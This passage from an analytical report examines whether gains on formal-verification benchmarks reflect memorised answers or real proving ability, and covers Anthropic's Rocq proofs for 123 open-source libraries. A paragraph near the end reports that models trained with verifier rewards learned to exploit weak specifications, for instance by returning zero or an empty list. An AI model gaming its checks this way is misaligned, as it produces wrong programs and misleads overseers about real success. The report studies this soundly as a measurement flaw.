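| All from MBPP and CloverBench | 29% | 85% |
| Those and half of the GitHub programs | 64% | 70% |
| Those and three quarters of the GitHub programs | 82% | 39% |
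| All | 100% | Unknown |

In the last case, there are no unseen programs, so a clean rate cannot be estimated. When most programs are exposed, the estimate also depends heavily on the model's success rate on them. In the fifth row, if the model solved 95% of the exposed programs instead of all of them, the clean rate would be 62% instead of 39%. Training on a program does not guarantee that a model remembers its proof, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic.

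The clean rate covers only the unseen programs, which may be harder or easier than the rest, so it may differ from the score the model would have had on the whole benchmark without exposure. The MBPP programs are relatively easy, so Opus 4.1 would probably have solved most of them anyway.

A similar calculation limits how much of the rise since 2024 could come from remembering the MBPP programs. Suppose Claude 3 Opus had seen none of them and Opus 4.1 remembered them all. If Claude 3 Opus solved 68% of them, its overall average, remembering the rest would add about seven points to Opus 4.1's total score. If it solved only the 44% that need no annotations, the gain would be about 12 points. Either way, at least nine of the 21 points must have another cause.

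Exposure to the GitHub programs could explain the whole rise. A model as capable as Claude 3 Opus would score 89% if it newly remembered a representative two thirds of the programs. But the programs were public before 2024, and Claude 3 Opus may have trained on many of them too. Exposure would therefore contribute to the rise only if newer models saw more of the programs or remembered them better. Both are plausible because DafnyBench put all the answers in one public collection.

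### MBPP tasks in Verus-Bench

If high scores came mainly from familiarity with the exercises, models should do best on tasks from the most familiar sources. Yang and colleagues tested AutoVerus and a simpler baseline on Verus-Bench with the same model, GPT-4o, so their results allow a useful comparison.

| Tasks | GPT-4o with repeated prompting | AutoVerus with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 78 from MBPP | 43 (55%) | 68 (87%) |
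| 72 from other sources | 24 (33%) | 69 (96%) |

The baseline had a higher success rate on the MBPP tasks than on the others, as exposure would predict, while AutoVerus did the reverse. Both used GPT-4o with the same training data, so exposure alone cannot explain why AutoVerus solved 70 more tasks. Most of these additional tasks came from outside MBPP. AutoVerus was particularly suited to the Diffy tasks, which need the kind of loop invariants that its prompts and repair steps target.

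GPT-4o may have known the Python solutions to the MBPP exercises, and this familiarity may have helped both systems. But the difference between the two columns measures the value of a tool, whereas the rise in DafnyBench success rates from 2024 to 2025 mainly measures differences between models.

### Original tasks and translations in the vericoding benchmark

The vericoding benchmark allows a different test. A published, verified Dafny program gives models an answer to learn from in Dafny, but not in Verus or Lean. If direct recall matters, models should do unusually well when a task is in its original language. The table shows the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved.

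| Source | Original formal language | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum | Dafny | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| Verified Cogen | Verus | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Verina | Lean | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| HumanEval | Lean, in CLEVER's version | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| All sources, including APPS and NumPy | Mixed | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

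The models solved 71.9% of the DafnyBench tasks in Dafny, compared with 82.2% of all the Dafny tasks. Direct recall of public solutions should have made the DafnyBench rate higher than the overall rate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures don't quite agree. The Dafny rates for the eight sources, weighted by the number of tasks, average only about 80%. The gap is also much smaller for single models, such as Opus 4.1, which solved 67.0% of the DafnyBench tasks and 67.5% of all the Dafny tasks. The safest conclusion is that the models had no visible advantage on tasks whose Dafny solutions were public.

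Even this doesn't rule out recall, because weak specifications could have raised the success rates on tasks from other sources and hidden an advantage from recall on the DafnyBench tasks.

Verus gives the opposite result. The models solved 77.9% of the Verified Cogen tasks, which JetBrains Research wrote in Verus, compared with 44.3% of all the Verus tasks. Recall could explain the higher rate, but the tasks could also be easier, since they had the highest success rate in Dafny and one of the highest in Lean.

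Odds make the comparison across languages fairer, because success rates in Dafny are already close to 100%. In Verus, the models solved about 3.5 Verified Cogen tasks for each one they failed, compared with 0.8 for all tasks, so the odds were about four times as high. They were about five times as high in Dafny, where these tasks are translations, and about twice as high in Lean. On this measure, the advantage in Verus, the original language, is no larger than in Dafny. But the Dafny figure depends on only seven unsolved tasks, so a few more failures would change it considerably.

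Translation quality also complicates the comparison. The Verified Cogen specifications already used Rust's types correctly, unlike many of the Verus translations from DafnyBench. Translating a task from Verus to Dafny can also make it easier, because the proof no longer has to rule out overflow.

The results for individual models give some reason to suspect exposure. GPT-5 was the best model in Verus overall, scoring 30.9% against 24.6% for Opus 4.1. But on the Verified Cogen tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 63.4% and GPT-5 scored 49.4%. Opus 4.1 may have trained on more of the public Verus programs, or GPT-5 may be better at working around awkward translations.

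The Lean results do not look like a simple recall effect, since models solved only 8.1% of CLEVER's original Lean tasks but 93.2% of the Dafny tasks for the same HumanEval problems. However, half of CLEVER's specifications are faulty, and a model wrote the Dafny specifications separately from the Python problems, so the two sets of tasks differ in far more than language.

The table also simplifies Verina's original language, since more than half of its tasks began as Dafny programs. A model given a newly translated Dafny specification could therefore recognise the original program.

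Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether adding a plain-language description helped models on 157 Verina tasks. If models recognised exercises mainly by their descriptions, success rates should have risen. In Dafny, the share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6%, and GPT-5's score fell from 76.4% to 68.8%. This is weak evidence against recall, because a function's name and specification may be enough to identify a familiar exercise.

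BigNum comes closest to a set of unseen tasks, because Bursuc and colleagues wrote its specifications from scratch. It had the lowest success rate in Dafny even though each model had ten attempts instead of the usual five. This could be because models relied on familiar programs in the other tasks, but the builders also considered BigNum especially hard. Researchers would need new tasks as hard as the old ones to separate the two explanations.

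### New Dafny tasks from programming contests

*AxDafny* introduces another set of new specifications, LCB-Pro-Dafny, made from 250 problems in a programming-contest benchmark. The model receives a description and a specification and must write the program and its proof. AxDafny solved 56.4% of the tasks, including 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 on its own solved 11.6% in a single attempt.

These rates are far below the DafnyBench scores, but the tasks are different, so the drop from 92.7% to 56.4% isn't a valid estimate of contamination.

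Comparing the order of the models is more useful, because every model faces the same change in difficulty:

| Model in AxDafny | DafnyBench | 100 easy LCB-Pro-Dafny tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 88.9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 85.3% | 75% |

Gemini leads on the old programs, while GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning leads on the new tasks. We would expect this pattern if Gemini had learned more of DafnyBench's answers, but also if Gemini were better at adding annotations and GPT-5.5 better at designing programs that are easy to verify. With only 100 tasks, the nine-point lead could partly be chance. Both models may also have known the contest problems already.

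### Scores on the other benchmarks

Scores on several other suites have risen even faster, though usually under different conditions.

| Benchmark and task | Earlier result | Later result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-Bench, annotations | GPT-4o, 44.7% | AutoVerus with GPT-4o, 91.3% in 2025 | A specialised tool |
| CLEVER, specifications | 3 of 161 problems in 2025 | Claude Code, 81.3% in 2026 | An agent, and probably a smaller set of problems |
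| CLEVER, programs and proofs | GPT-5, 3.7% in 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 65% in 2026 | An agent instead of five attempts |
| Lean vericoding | GPT-5, 17.9% of 2,361 tasks in 2025 | GPT-5.4, 95.0% of 423 tasks in 2026 | A much smaller set of tasks |

The result for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes from a research summary on ScienceToStartup, a website that rates research for commercial potential. According to the summary, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of CLEVER's problems. CLEVER's equivalence test accepted 81.3%, apparently counting only problems with correct references.

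The third row gives some of the strongest benchmark evidence that models became better at writing proofs. In 2025, nine models together solved only 13 of CLEVER's 161 problems when they had to write a program and prove it correct. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 104 in 2026, including 70 with no known fault. CLEVER also has few reference proofs that a model could have memorised.

Exposure to public solutions may still have helped, because verified Dafny and Verus versions of many HumanEval problems are public, and people may have posted Lean solutions after CLEVER appeared. The switch from allowing five attempts to using an agent that can test its work repeatedly also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model itself.

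*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows how much a tool can raise the success rate without a change of model. Its Lean tool breaks a proof into smaller goals, works on each and revises failed proofs. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, it raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Those percentages match six and nine solved tasks out of 13, so the sample may have been very small. On Verina, the tool solved seven of 42 previously unsolved tasks. The Verina result is useful progress on hard tasks, but not a new score for the whole benchmark.

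The same thesis describes a rise that had little to do with better proofs. Its author trained open models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS and rewarded them whenever Dafny accepted an answer. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After the author removed tasks with weak specifications and let models respond to error messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different tasks and methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first rise was spurious.

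A model can learn that returning zero or an empty list often satisfies the verifier, then do the same on new tasks. A vericoding success rate can therefore rise on completely unseen tasks, without any leaked answers, while the programs remain wrong.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

A recent project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem tested Claude on a kind of proof it is unlikely to have seen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

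The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that try to crash a library by feeding it many generated inputs. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but the project turned the expected outcome into a theorem about all inputs below a fixed size. Claude then wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume that each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, or faults that involve several threads or real hardware.

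OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a buffer.

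Those bugs are a particularly good reason to doubt that Claude was recalling published proofs. If a program can crash on an allowed input, the theorem that it never crashes is false, so nobody can have published a valid proof of it. Claude had to change the program to make the theorem true. A published proof could have existed for the programs that needed no patch, but it would have had to cover the same compiled instructions and use the same model of the machine.

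Claude had probably seen the libraries' source code, their documentation and discussions of old bugs, which would help it understand why a piece of code was safe. But it would still have to turn that understanding into a complete formal proof about the compiled program, so the results are strong evidence that it can produce new proofs.

The 239 test programs don't give a success rate comparable with those above, because they include only the programs for which Claude succeeded. Anthropic also had targets that Claude could not prove. A comparable rate would need a fixed list of all the targets, the same time and computing limits for each model, and a rule on whether a model may patch the program. Patching was useful here because the aim was to make software safer.

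The property is also narrower than most benchmark specifications. A decompression program that exits normally after producing the wrong output would still satisfy the theorem. OpenNET also describes two other parts of the project that aimed at more complete specifications. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression followed the published standard for the format. In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that the interpreter followed a formal description of Python's behavior.

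The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and through CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This comparison tested whether the formal description matched Python as people use it, which the proof could not test.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of the programs Claude could not prove. Those specifications could become tasks for a future benchmark, but a benchmark made only from Claude's failures would put Claude at a disadvantage against other models. Later models could be trained on the published proofs and then succeed on those programs by recalling them.
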